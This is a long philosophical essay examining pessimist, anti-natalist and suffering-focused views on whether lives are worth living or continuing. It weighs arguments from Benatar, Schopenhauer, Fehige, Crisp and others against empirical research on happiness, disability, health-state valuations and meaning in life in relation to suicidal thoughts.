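The proof seems to confuse whole lives with remaining lives. Ruth's whole life totals −80, so by this measure living it was not better than never living. Her remaining life is worth +20, so it is better for her to keep living than to die. Both statements are true, and they do not conflict because they cover different periods.

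Matheson tries to prevent this reply by defining a life as a way of living, with its own pattern of activity over some period. On this definition, one person usually lives several lives, and may begin a new one when she changes career, starts a family or has a religious conversion. The rest of Ruth's life then counts as a life, or as several, and since it is worth living, nihilism is false.

The definition makes the proof valid, but it also changes what nihilism means. The view that no life is worth living now implies that no stretch of anyone's life is worth living, not even a happy decade after a miserable youth. Benatar doesn't believe this, since he allows that there are times of relief and pleasure and says that life is bad "taken as a whole". If "life" means a whole life, the contradiction disappears, and if it means any stretch of living, Benatar is not a nihilist.

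Lines 2 and 5 may also use "not lived" in different senses. The alternative to a whole life is never existing, while the alternative to a remaining life is dying now, which Benatar thinks is bad in itself. Suppose someone's remaining life would be worth −5 and annihilation now would be worth −10, an evil she would partly avoid by dying later. Living on could then be better than dying now, even though those years would be worse than nothing. This reply is coherent, but it depends on the annihilation view and shares its problems.

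The proof does work against someone who thinks that no stretch of any life is better than death. She cannot consistently say that it is sometimes better to go on living, though this does little more than restate her view.

### A conclusion from Benatar or a refutation of him

If Benatar's premises do imply pro-mortalism, someone who is sure of the premises will accept that conclusion, but someone who is surer that most people are better off living will reject at least one premise. Both rely on the same inference, which does not determine whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise.

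Sullivan-Bissett and her co-author on the 2012 paper disagreed about what this implication shows. According to Benatar, one took it as a refutation of his view and the other thought his arguments were sound. Sullivan-Bissett has since said that she was not the one who meant it as a refutation, and that an unexpected consequence does not trouble her.

Benatar told another author that if Epicurus is right, pro-mortalism is not absurd, because death harms nobody. This is a fair answer to an argument that uses Epicurus, but it does not answer Leak, who allows that death can be a serious loss. On that assumption, it is very hard to believe that most people would be better off dying now, and this counts against the premises that imply it. Benatar would attribute our disbelief to optimism. Even if he is right that people are biased, he would have to show that the bias is large enough to hide the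 fact that most of their futures are bad overall.

Anyone who rejects Leak's conclusion can keep the asymmetry, because it concerns people who never exist and implies nothing about death on its own. They need to reject the premise that most people have more bad than good ahead of them. But Benatar also needs a bleak view of life to get from the asymmetry to the claim that having children is wrong, so rejecting that premise would weaken his anti-natalism too.

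## The view that only suffering counts

Benatar accepts that pleasure is good for the people who have it. Some philosophers deny this. They hold that future suffering counts against a life, but future happiness does not in itself count in its favor. For them, a meal is worth having because it ends hunger, and a friendship because it prevents loneliness. If they are right, a depressed woman who counts her pains and ignores her pleasures isn't being inconsistent.

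### Schopenhauer on pleasure as relief

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) thought that a single blind striving, the will to live, underlies everything, and that each person is an appearance of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* explains that he saw human life as divided between boredom and pain, which includes want and stress. In his view, we suffer while we lack something, and once we get it we either want something else or grow bored.

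On this account, pleasure is only the easing of a want. *Minimalist Axiologies* (Ajantaival, 2024) describes the two kinds of pleasure Schopenhauer recognised. Pleasures of satisfaction remove a want, as drinking removes thirst. Pleasures of distraction make us less aware of one, as a card game takes a patient's mind off his broken leg. Both feel good only by comparison with what came before.

Schopenhauer treated boredom as evidence for his pessimism. If life had positive value in itself, he argued, merely existing would satisfy us and nobody would be bored. This argument has some force against Nagel's claim that being alive is good whatever a life contains. But it doesn't show that the things in a life have no value, since they could be good even if merely existing is dull.

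Schopenhauer nevertheless rejected suicide as a solution. He thought a person's death leaves the will to live untouched, because she was only one of its appearances. He wrote that suicide "denies only the individual, not the species", and compared the will to a rainbow, which stays in place while the drops that form it change. He also thought suicide is itself an act of willing, because the person still wants life and objects only to the conditions she lives under. He recommended giving up craving through self-denial and detachment. He thought this could fill a life with peace and joy, but that very few people manage it.

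Few philosophers now accept his metaphysics, and without it the comparison with the rainbow is irrelevant, since someone asking about her own good is asking about the individual. His remark about conditions holds up better. A man who says he can't bear to live may mean that he can't bear to live with his debts or his loneliness. If so, he has a reason to change those things.

### Fehige on satisfied preferences

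Christoph Fehige defends a similar claim about preferences without relying on Schopenhauer's metaphysics. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and never having the preference are equally good. He calls this antifrustrationism. On this view, a frustrated preference is worse than either, so what matters is having as few frustrated preferences as possible.

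Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. Her wish comes true, but we seem to have done her no good. Ajantaival reports that Peter Singer once compared the same idea to bookkeeping, in which creating a preference enters a debit and satisfying it only cancels that debit.

Nebel's conditional goods have a similar structure, but he says that satisfying one is neither better than cancelling it nor equally good. Fehige says the two are exactly equal, both for the new preferences of people already alive and for the preferences of people not yet born.

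The tree example is convincing, but it may only show that satisfying a desire isn't good in itself. The widower benefited from choral singing because he enjoyed it, and Fehige would need to show that this enjoyment has no value either.

### Value as the absence of problems

Negative utilitarianism makes reducing suffering the aim of morality. Karl Popper suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that policy should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all rather than the greatest happiness. This is an attractive rule for governments, which are better at preventing famine than at making people joyful. Negative utilitarians go further and say that the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering in the world. Whether happiness is good for the person who has it is a separate question, about value rather than what people ought to do.

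Several recent writers measure how well things go only by the absence of something bad. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* lists candidates for this bad thing, including cravings, disturbances, pain, frustrated preferences and unmet needs. Ajantaival calls all such views minimalist.

According to Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, an experience is bad for someone to the extent that it contains cravings, which are felt needs for the present experience to change. On this view, someone absorbed in her work, someone resting contentedly, and someone in dreamless sleep are all in a perfect state. Pleasure helps by keeping cravings away, but a person who feels no need for more pleasure is no worse off without it. Gloor offers this only as an account of how good an experience is at a given moment, and allows that other things may matter too.

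Ajantaival gives two main reasons for accepting views of this kind. The first comes from introspection. When he and others examine their pleasant experiences, they find nothing that is the opposite of suffering in the way that +5 is the opposite of −5. They suspect that people mistake a drop in discomfort for something positive. The second reason comes from comparing a completely untroubled life with one that alternates between unbearable agony and intense bliss. If happiness can always make up for suffering, the life with agony is better as long as it contains enough bliss, and many people find that hard to accept.

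The comparison of the two lives does count against the claim that happiness can make up for any suffering, however severe. But someone can reject that claim and still think that a good holiday makes up for a delayed flight. The comparison therefore supports the weaker view that happiness is good but can't outweigh the worst suffering.

### Agony that no happiness outweighs

Roger Crisp defends a version of the weaker view in *Pessimism about the Future*. His main subject is whether it would be bad if an asteroid ended all sentient life, but part of his argument concerns a single life. He aims to show only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as the alternatives.

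Crisp begins with discontinuities, in which no amount of one thing can match some amount of another. Some people think that enjoying a Jane Austen novel is worth more than any number of cold lemonades on hot days, though each lemonade is worth something. Similarly, some would say that a year of agony is worse than any number of years with a sore hangnail. If there can be discontinuities between two goods and between two bads, Crisp sees no reason to rule out one between a bad and a good. He proposes that an hour of severe torture may be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it, and that adding friendship, knowledge and achievement might not help.

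A well-known objection uses a series of hours, running from the hangnail to the torture, in which each hour is very slightly worse than the one before. Happiness can outweigh the first hour but supposedly not the last, so somewhere in the series a tiny increase in pain must produce an hour that happiness can't outweigh. Crisp answers that we can know that torture is agonising and a hangnail isn't without knowing exactly where agony begins, just as we can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. This is a fair answer to the demand for an exact boundary, but it is less good at explaining why so much should depend on crossing it, because nothing important happens when a man becomes bald.

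Crisp also considers splitting the hour of torture into 3,600 separate seconds, scattered across any finite number of happy years. Refusing all those years to avoid an occasional bad second looks like a clear mistake. Crisp suggests that people who think so are looking at each second alone and forgetting the total. He adds that torture includes dread, humiliation and despair, whose badness we can grasp only by imagining a longer stretch. But dread can hardly build up in one second, so this point also suggests that the scattered seconds really are less bad than the hour. Confining the claim to sustained torture would be safer.

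Most people who judge these cases have never been tortured. Crisp thinks that those who have may be more likely to accept his claim, and that they know better what torture is like. But even they may forget. He quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour and couldn't recall the pain between attacks. These are good reasons for humility about agony, but a person in agony may be just as unable to imagine being happy. Crisp allows that some good might be great enough to outweigh any amount of suffering, though he finds this less plausible.

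Crisp also quotes a case from William James in which millions of people live in a utopia on the condition that one lost soul is tortured for ever. Part of what revolts us is that one person suffers so that others can be happy. That unfairness is missing when the suffering and the happiness belong to the same life, so the case needs care here.

Even if Crisp's claim is true, it doesn't count against a life without such agony, however many ordinary troubles that life contains. It also doesn't count against going on once the agony is over, because past suffering is not part of the comparison, as in Ruth's case.

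Risk is a harder problem for the weaker view, because almost everyone has some small chance of terrible pain. If no amount of happiness can outweigh such pain, and we multiply values by probabilities in the usual way, then no amount of happiness can outweigh even a one-in-a-million chance of it. The weaker view would then have almost the same consequences as the view that happiness counts for nothing. But people drive across town to hear a band, knowing there is a tiny chance of a dreadful accident, and few of us think they are making a mistake. Someone who accepts Crisp's claim therefore has to give up this way of multiplying and say that very small risks can be worth taking. The more natural lesson of his argument is that preventing torture and treating severe pain are extremely urgent.

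### A stubbed toe and fifty happy years

The stronger view, that only suffering counts, has a consequence that critics think refutes it. Let *H* be all the happiness in a woman's future and *S* all the suffering. Her future is worth *H* − *S* on the symmetrical view, but −*S* if happiness has no positive weight.

*Value of her future = −S*

If only felt suffering counts, the value of a person's future can never be more than zero. Suppose a woman has fifty joyful years ahead of her, and the only bad thing in them is a stubbed toe. On this view, if she loses nothing that matters by dying, then dying painlessly now would be better for her than living those years.

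R. N. Smart made the best-known version of this objection in a short 1958 reply to Popper. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people would certainly suffer if humanity continued, so a negative utilitarian would have to say that the ruler should use it. Smart thought this showed that the theory was wicked. Like the example of the stubbed toe, his objection depends on the theory giving happiness no weight, though it is about a duty to act rather than what is good for one person.

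Jiwoon Hwang accepted the conclusion that ceasing to exist is always better for the individual. He argued from Benatar's asymmetry and the assumption that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves. Benatar says that the absence of pleasure is bad when it deprives somebody. Hwang replied that, for a hedonist, it is not bad even for a person who has existed.

Hwang's argument has the same gap as Epicurus's. Even if the assumption about pleasure and pain is true, death could still be bad because it prevents pleasure. Hwang therefore also needs the premise that missing pleasure is never worse than having it, which is the claim in dispute. Someone who is more confident that fifty joyful years are worth a stubbed toe than that this premise is true has good reason to reject it.

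### The replies

Most people who think that only suffering or frustration counts do not accept Hwang's conclusion. Some of their replies to it concern the woman's own good, while others concern only other people or what we may do to her.

On Fehige's view, living can still be better for her, because death frustrates preferences she already has. Suppose she has 20 plans that matter equally to her. If she dies now, all 20 fail. If she lives, only 3 fail, but she will also form new wants, 10 of which will go unsatisfied. That makes 13 frustrations if she lives and 20 if she dies, so living is better for her. A frustration counts even if she never experiences it, since on Fehige's view people needn't even be aware of their preferences.

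This is a real reason to live, but it is oddly easy to outweigh. If she lived longer and 30 of her new wants went unsatisfied, the total would be 33 and death would count as better, even if she also satisfied thousands of other wants and was delighted with her life. The reply also seems to offer least to someone who wants very little because of depression. Fehige can say that what counts is the attitude that person would have towards their future if they fully represented it to themselves. That may help, though Tully doubts that information alone creates desires.

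Another version keeps the usual list of goods but counts only their opposites. Ignorance, broken projects and loss of autonomy are bad for a person, while knowledge, success and freedom are merely the absence of those bads. Ajantaival notes that premature death could be one of these bads. The woman with the stubbed toe would then have a strong reason of her own to go on living, whatever she wants. But the obvious explanation of why dying early is bad for her is that she would miss many good years, and someone who gives those years no positive value can't appeal to that.

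People who think that only experience matters cannot give either reply, since a dead person experiences neither frustration nor the loss of her projects. Ajantaival holds a view of this kind, and he argues that a life can prevent more suffering than it contains. A nurse relieves pain every day, and a man who calls his brother each Sunday may be keeping him from despair. Happiness also matters on this view, because cheerful and rested people are better at helping others.

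These effects, including the grief that a death would cause, are real and often very large. But they give the woman reasons to live that concern other people. They do not imply that she would lose anything herself by dying, and her fifty years of joy still count only as a means. A hermit with the same joyful future and nobody to help would have no reason of this kind to live. It also seems wrong that a sick or lonely person should need to work out how useful she is before she can have a reason to go on living.

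Toby Ord similarly objected that, for a negative utilitarian, the best healthcare system would typically be the one that saved the fewest lives. Ajantaival calls this misleading because it leaves out the indirect and long-term effects of letting people die. He is right that no sensible negative utilitarian would close hospitals, given the fear and misery that would follow. But a surgeon who saves a child's life has surely benefited the child, as well as everyone who would have been frightened or bereaved.

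Other replies appeal to rules. Someone can believe that only suffering is bad and also believe that people have an inviolable right to their own lives, that killing is incompatible with a good character, or that no reasonable group would agree to live under a rule that allowed it. Even those who judge acts by their results have reason to follow firm rules against violence, since people who trust their own calculations about when to kill are likely to do terrible harm. These replies deal well with Smart's ruler, because they explain why he must not use the weapon and don't depend on adding up anyone's pleasures and pains.

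But they don't answer Hwang, because he was not discussing what a ruler may do. A rule against killing the woman protects her, but it doesn't settle whether her death would be bad for her. Someone might also accept a rule against taking one's own life, as Kant did, but Kant based that rule on duty, not on how much happiness lay ahead.

Finally, Ajantaival argues that the rival theories have worse implications. If enough happiness can always outweigh suffering, replacing untroubled people with others who endure unbearable agony along with great bliss could be an improvement. That is a serious problem for anyone who simply adds up happiness and suffering. But it doesn't support the view that only suffering counts, because one can avoid both conclusions by saying that happiness outweighs stubbed toes but not torture.

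### Happiness as something to live for

Critics reject all these views mainly because happiness seems good in itself, not just useful or better than feeling bad. Plato noticed in the *Republic* that some pleasures don't follow any pain. The smell of a flower can delight someone who wasn't longing for it and who feels no pain when it fades, so the pleasure doesn't seem to relieve any want.

A follower of Schopenhauer can say that the smell distracted her from a slight discomfort she hadn't noticed. Ajantaival prints Simon Knutsson's long list of everything that must be absent from a completely undisturbed state, from aches and boredom to worry and a sense of effort. Hardly anyone is ever free of all of these, so there is nearly always something a pleasure might have relieved. This defence makes the theory hard to refute but also hard to support, because a defender can explain any pleasure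 by pointing to some faint disturbance.

The size of a pleasure is a better test of whether pleasure is only relief from suffering. If it were, it could be no greater than the suffering it removed. But a man who is only very slightly bored may be overjoyed when an old friend knocks at the door, and his boredom was too mild to account for his joy. A defender of the view could say that he had been lonely without realising it, but there may be no other sign of this.

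Gloor's view faces a further difficulty with people who feel no need. Suppose two friends are camping and one is in dreamless sleep when the northern lights appear. The other wakes her. She gets cold feet, watches the sky in amazement for an hour and goes happily back to sleep. If she had stayed asleep, she would have had no craving and no cold feet, and if nobody had mentioned the lights, no regret. If only cravings and discomfort count, that hour was bad for her. Most people would say her friend did her a kindness. Fehige could agree, because the sleeper would have wanted to see the lights if she had been able to picture them. A defender of tranquilism would have to look outside her experience to find any benefit.

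The tranquilist will answer that the sleeper lacked nothing from her own point of view. That is true, but a life can have room for improvement even if the person living it is unaware of it. Someone who has never heard music doesn't miss it, but hearing it may still make her life better.

Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. Ajantaival argues that recognising suffering alone is simpler than recognising both suffering and an opposite. But a critic can also use a single scale, running from worse experiences to better ones. They disagree about whether the scale stops at contentment or continues into delight, and the hour under the northern lights suggests that it continues.

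Happiness can give someone a reason to continue living even if suffering counts for more. If she counted each unit of suffering three times, a year with 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering would be worth 10 − 6, or +4, so she would still have a reason to live through it for her own sake.

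## Evidence on how people weigh the good and bad in their lives

Whether such a sum is positive for most people depends on how much happiness and suffering their lives contain and how heavily each should count. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* treats these as separate variables, since people can agree about one and disagree about the other. Benatar believes the bad in human lives outweighs the good, although most people say their lives are going well.

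### Hours people would skip

The psychologist Matt Killingsworth and two colleagues contacted 8,500 people at random times of day and asked what they were doing and how long it would last. They then asked whether people would skip to the end of the activity if doing so had no bad consequences, so that someone making tea, for example, would immediately find herself drinking it. On average, people chose to skip about 40 per cent of their waking hours, according to Abdaal's *The Skip Test*, which takes the figures from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The study was still unpublished when the book came out in 2022.

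critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living* (2022) works out that an average American would skip 23 years of adult life, and assumes that people skip only what is worse than nothing. Even if that is right, the number of hours does not tell us how bad they are. Suppose a woman is awake for 100 hours in a week. She would skip 40 slightly unpleasant hours worth −1 each and keep 60 hours worth +2 each. Her week is still worth +80. If the hours she would skip were agonising, it could be worth far less than zero.

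People may also skip things they enjoy, such as a pleasant drive to a theme park, because they are impatient for what comes next. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill gives two reasons for doubting that impatience explains the result. In a smaller study, people looking back on their day chose to skip a similar amount of it, even though they had nothing left to be impatient for. Happier people also skipped less, whereas happy and unhappy people would skip equally often if they skipped whatever was less enjoyable than the next thing.

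These are good replies, but they don't show that every skipped hour was bad. People may not mind giving up a mildly pleasant hour once it is over, just as Parfit's hospital patient minds past pain less than future pain. Happier people may also be more patient.

In the question, people also keep the results of whatever they skip. A cleaner who skipped her shift would still get paid and go straight to her evening. If she died, she would lose the evening too, so wanting to skip part of a life is quite different from wanting to lose the rest of it.

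Simpler surveys of feelings have more positive results. MacAskill's notes quote a 2018 finding by Ed Diener and colleagues that 74 per cent of respondents had more positive than negative feelings the day before, and 18 per cent had more negative ones. MacAskill gives these figures little weight because the researchers counted feelings without measuring their strength, and a person who feels depressed is typically much further from neutral than a person who smiles once.

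### Living it again

Another approach is to ask people whether they would live their lives again. In ARK (2018), a survey of sixteen-year-olds in Northern Ireland, 43 per cent agreed that if they could live their lives over, they would want them to be the same. Another 38 per cent disagreed, and 19 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Half of the boys agreed, compared with 39 per cent of the girls.

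A girl who would have chosen a different school, or spent more time with her grandfather, should disagree with the statement however happy she is, so the answers do not show that 38 per cent wished they had never lived. The question has the same fault as Baier's test, which requires people to want an exact repetition of their lives.

YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* reports that 52 per cent of Britons would like another life after they die, 23 per cent would not, and the rest are unsure. The question was about a new life, so the answers may reflect curiosity more than satisfaction with the present one. When YouGov asked people whether they would like to live for ever at an age of their choice, with their minds intact, 41 per cent said yes and 42 per cent said no. Few of those who said no can have meant that their lives were bad, since people can enjoy something without wanting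 it to last for ever.

### States rated worse than death

To compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, health economists usually use a scale on which full health is 1 and being dead is 0. They may place an illness on this scale by asking people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness. Someone who answers seven gives the illness a value of 0.7.

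Some people say that they would rather die at once than spend ten years in a certain state. In older British studies, interviewers then asked them to compare immediate death with some years in that state followed by years in full health, ten years in all. Suppose a man thinks six years in the state and four healthy years would be exactly as good as dying at once. If *v* is the value he gives to a year in the state, then

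*6v + 4 = 0, so v = −0.67*

This calculation could produce values as low as −39, so researchers compressed the negative answers to keep them above −1. Their averages therefore depend partly on how they treated extreme answers.

Paul Dolan (1997), in *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States*, used interviews with about 3,000 British adults to value 243 combinations of problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. The worst combination scored −0.594, and about a third of the combinations scored below zero. Nancy Devlin and colleagues (2018) later interviewed about 1,000 adults in England, using a more detailed questionnaire, a different way of valuing the worst states, and different statistics. The worst state scored −0.285, and only about one in twenty scored below zero. Much of the difference probably comes from the methods, though opinion may also have changed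 in the twenty years between the interviews.

Most people in these studies were imagining a state they had never been in, so a value below zero reflects how bad they expected it to be. It doesn't show that someone living in that state would be better off dead. People with serious disabilities often describe their lives very differently from how people without those disabilities imagine them.

### Disability from the inside and the outside

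Diener and Diener (1996) cite a survey in which 93 per cent of people with extreme quadriplegia were glad to be alive and 84 per cent considered their lives average or better. In another survey they cite, 68 per cent of disabled adults were at least somewhat satisfied with their lives. They also cite a study of people with severe multiple disabilities, most of them unemployed and unmarried, in which 82 per cent were satisfied with their social lives.

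Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) compared 49 kidney patients on dialysis with 49 healthy people in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. Participants recorded their mood on a handheld device at intervals during a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy participants. Yet healthy people predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis.

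One explanation is that outsiders think mainly about the loss. A man imagining paralysis may picture the day he learns he won't walk again, and forget that years later he would mostly think about his work, his children or football. If so, the outsiders are wrong and the patients' reports are accurate.

A rival explanation is that patients use the scale differently. After months in hospital, a woman may call a day "good" because she slept and had no fever, though she would once have called the same day poor. Her rating could rise without any change in how she feels. Recording moods as they happen reduces memory errors, but it does not ensure that two people mean the same thing by "good".

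Selection may also matter, because the most ill or unhappy people may not take part. All three explanations could be partly true. But none of them gives a reason to trust an outsider's guess over what disabled people say about their own lives, and if the scales are the problem, better questions might correct it. The findings also don't imply that disability does people no harm, since a dialysis patient may be as cheerful as her neighbours and still wish she didn't need dialysis.

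### Optimism, adaptation and comparison

Benatar argues against trusting people's favourable reports about their lives because people are too optimistic, adapt to bad conditions, and judge their lives against other people's. All three tendencies are real, but they affect the reports in different ways.

The best-known evidence of optimism concerns the future. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 students to compare their chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn later argued that unbiased people could produce some of this pattern. For example, if one person in twenty will get a disease, and everyone has good information about their own risk, most people can correctly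 say that their risk is below average.

Optimism about the future does not show that people are wrong about how they feel now. Their reports about the past are more doubtful. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, point out that to judge a past period, people must remember their feelings and combine them correctly, and that they make errors in both. But these errors need not make life seem better than it was. In the dialysis study, the healthy participants thought their own mood was worse than their records showed.

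A man who remembers a miserable holiday as delightful is wrong about the holiday, but his pleasure in remembering it is real. So is his pleasure in looking forward to a promotion he won't get. Optimism can therefore make someone's report of his life false while making the life itself a little better, as Benatar accepts. Neither Weinstein's study nor the work on memory shows a bias large enough to make people whose lives contain more bad than good believe the opposite.

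Adaptation is different because, when it is complete, a person's report of how happy they are is true. MacAskill's notes give the example of someone who is unhappy after permanently injuring her leg but later becomes as happy as she was before. She is right if she says she is happy again, and her life is better than it would have been if she had not adapted.

Researchers disagree about how far people adapt. Philip Brickman and colleagues (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, asked 29 people paralysed in accidents to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. They averaged 2.96, above the middle of the scale but well below the comparison group's 3.82. Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British surveys that followed the same people for years, and found that life satisfaction dropped after the onset of long-term disability and recovered little. This lasting drop suggests that people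 do not adapt to everything, and that such ratings can reflect real and lasting harm.

Benatar could reply that people sometimes adapt by wanting less. A woman who gives up hope of an education may stop being unhappy about it, but her contentment does not show that she has lost nothing. This is a serious objection to measuring a life only by how satisfied the person is. But someone who makes it counts education as good regardless of how she feels about it, and so should also count her friendships and knowledge. People also adapt to good things. They may stop noticing a kind husband or a warm house, so adaptation could make people's ratings of their lives too low as well as too high.

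What a rating means depends partly on who people compare themselves with, which psychologists call the reference group effect. If everyone a man knows has a bad back, he may ignore his own when he rates his health. Benatar concludes that we overlook shared evils. But we would also overlook shared goods, such as being able to see or to enjoy a joke, for the same reason. A rating based on comparison can show that a man thinks he is doing better than his neighbours, but not whether all of them are doing well or badly.

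This objection applies less to questions about how someone feels at the moment. A man can say he is enjoying his soup without knowing how much his neighbours enjoy theirs. Comparing himself with them may still make his life better or worse through pride or envy, but he really has these feelings, so they are not errors in his report.

### How much happiness outweighs suffering?

Even if we could measure happiness and suffering perfectly, we would still not know how to weigh them against each other. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people weigh them.

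In the first, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some participants read that each person was either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Others read that everyone spent part of their time in each condition. Both groups then said how much happiness the world would need for its existence to be better than its nonexistence. On average, the first group said about 76 per cent of people would have to be happy, and the second said people would have to be happy about 75 per cent of the time, or roughly three parts happiness to one of suffering.

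This doesn't show that people count suffering three times as heavily as equally strong happiness, because participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. The researchers therefore gave another 356 participants a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with 1 unit in either direction being very mild. The table compares their answers with the share of happy people at which a simple sum of happiness and suffering would be zero, taking "mild" as 1 and "extreme" as 100.

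| Happy people | Unhappy people | Happy share participants required | Happy share at which the sum is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

In the top two rows, participants wanted more happiness than a simple sum requires, especially when the feelings were extreme. This supports the idea that people give suffering extra weight. But in the third row they wanted less happiness than the sum requires, even though the suffering was extreme. In the last row they wanted a majority of blissful people to make up for very slight unhappiness. No single weight for suffering explains all four answers. Participants were probably responding partly to the proportion of happy people, and perhaps thinking that most people in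 a decent world should be happy.

*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the life ratings in the World Happiness Report, an annual international comparison, and gets a negative total. The inconsistent answers are one reason to doubt this calculation. Another is that a total for the world does not show whether individual lives are bad. Contestabile (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Human Condition*, acknowledges that, judging by such surveys, more people are happy than suffering. Giving extra weight to the minority's suffering may make the total negative, but it does not make anyone else's life bad for them.

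People become much more cautious when they imagine causing the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and the least pleasure that would have changed anyone's mind was 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to several people for one minute each, all but one participant said that no number of people would be enough.

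Fourteen people are too few to support a general conclusion, and as with James's lost soul, their refusal may reflect a rule against hurting one person to please another. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) sets out an argument, based on general principles about populations, that no amount of well-being can compensate for sufficiently deep suffering. This argument does not depend on how these participants answered.

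### Is it good to add happy people?

Caviola and colleagues also found that participants thought it was good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This is awkward for defenders of the procreation asymmetry, who often appeal to common sense.

An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, had similar results. Participants considered a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent thought it was morally relevant whether the child's life would be full of suffering and whether it would be full of happiness. Only 15 per cent thought that the suffering alone was relevant.

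A defender of the asymmetry can use McMahan's distinction to reply that happiness may matter only because it cancels suffering. She can also say that an outcome may be good even if nobody has a duty to bring it about. These replies protect part of her view, but most of these participants did not share Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people.

In another study by Spears, participants' answers about good and bad lives were less symmetrical. When everyone's life would be bad, 69 per cent preferred a smaller population to a larger one. Only 46 per cent preferred the larger population when everyone's life would be excellent, and 35 per cent when the lives would be merely good. Some participants mentioned overpopulation, so their answers may partly reflect worries about crowding.

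Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, says some of Caviola and colleagues' results seem contradictory, because people seem to give suffering extra weight when judging existing populations but not when considering whether to add new people. He has only weak confidence in the finding about new people because he expects answers to change with the options people are given.

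There are also reasons to doubt that these judgements show what is truly valuable. Participants thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable and so raised the average. Almost no philosophers accept this, and participants themselves gave more weight to the total when the researchers prompted them to reflect. In *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers warns against simply accepting lay people's intuitive reactions. Even if everyone agreed that three parts of happiness outweigh one of suffering, they could all be wrong, so someone can accept the data and still reject the ratio.

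### Where zero is

Many surveys of life satisfaction ask people to place themselves on a ladder from step 0, the worst possible life for them, to step 10, the best. To estimate from the answers how many lives are bad on balance, a researcher must also decide which step is neutral. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being, defines the neutral point as the level equivalent to non-existence and calls the evidence about it "critically scarce".

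MacAskill's notes discuss a British study in which 70 people gave answers about where neutral lies on the ladder. About half implied that no step was below neutral, while a significant minority implied that step 0 was infinitely bad. Some had misunderstood the question. About 5 per cent of the world's people put themselves on step 0 or 1, so about that many are below neutral if it is just above step 1. The share rises to about 10 per cent if neutral is just above step 2, and is far higher if neutral is step 5.

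Even if we agreed on a neutral point, we could not tell from a person's current rating whether their life is worth continuing. A woman who puts herself on step 1 after losing her job and her home is rating her present life. She may be on step 6 in two years, and those better years would count in favour of going on even if her life today is below neutral. A low rating given during a suicidal crisis likewise does not measure the person's future.

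Whether people want to live longer also seems to depend more on what they expect from the future than on how satisfied they are now. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about treatments that would greatly extend their lives, 42 per cent of those who were optimistic about their own future wanted them, compared with 28 per cent of those who were pessimistic. Their views on the treatments were not significantly related to how satisfied they were with their lives at the time.

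## Evidence on whether people in despair can judge their future

The deprivation account and Cholbi's view also depend on what people expect from the future, and people who wonder whether to go on living often form those expectations in despair.

### Meaning and suicidal thoughts

People who find their lives meaningful tend to have fewer suicidal thoughts. Costanza, Prelati and Pompili (2019), in *The Meaning in Life in Suicidal Patients*, reviewed 37 studies and found this pattern repeatedly. Several studies also linked a sense of meaning to fewer suicide attempts. Only one study covered deaths by suicide, and the reviewers had only its abstract.

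Much of this evidence is weak. Twenty-four of the studies measured everything at a single time, so they can't show whether the loss of meaning or the suicidal thoughts came first. The reviewers scored each study's quality from 0 to 14, and the average was 7.2. Some studies took their measure of meaning from a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts in old age, which makes a link between meaning and suicidal thoughts less surprising.

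The better studies followed people over time. In one, students who found more meaning in their lives had fewer suicidal thoughts about two months later, even after the researchers controlled for depression, anxiety, gratitude and social support. In a study of soldiers returning from deployment, this link seemed to grow stronger between six and twelve months, but the change was not statistically significant.

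Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the meaning in life and suicidal ideation*, pooled studies of Chinese samples and found a correlation of −0.387 between meaning in life and suicidal thoughts. Squaring this gives 0.15, so differences in meaning statistically account for about 15 per cent of the differences in suicidal thoughts. That is a substantial link by the standards of psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

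Like the review Cholbi cites, these studies are about how suicidal thoughts arise. They don't show whether a lack of meaning justifies anyone in dying, because something can cause suicidal thoughts without justifying suicide.

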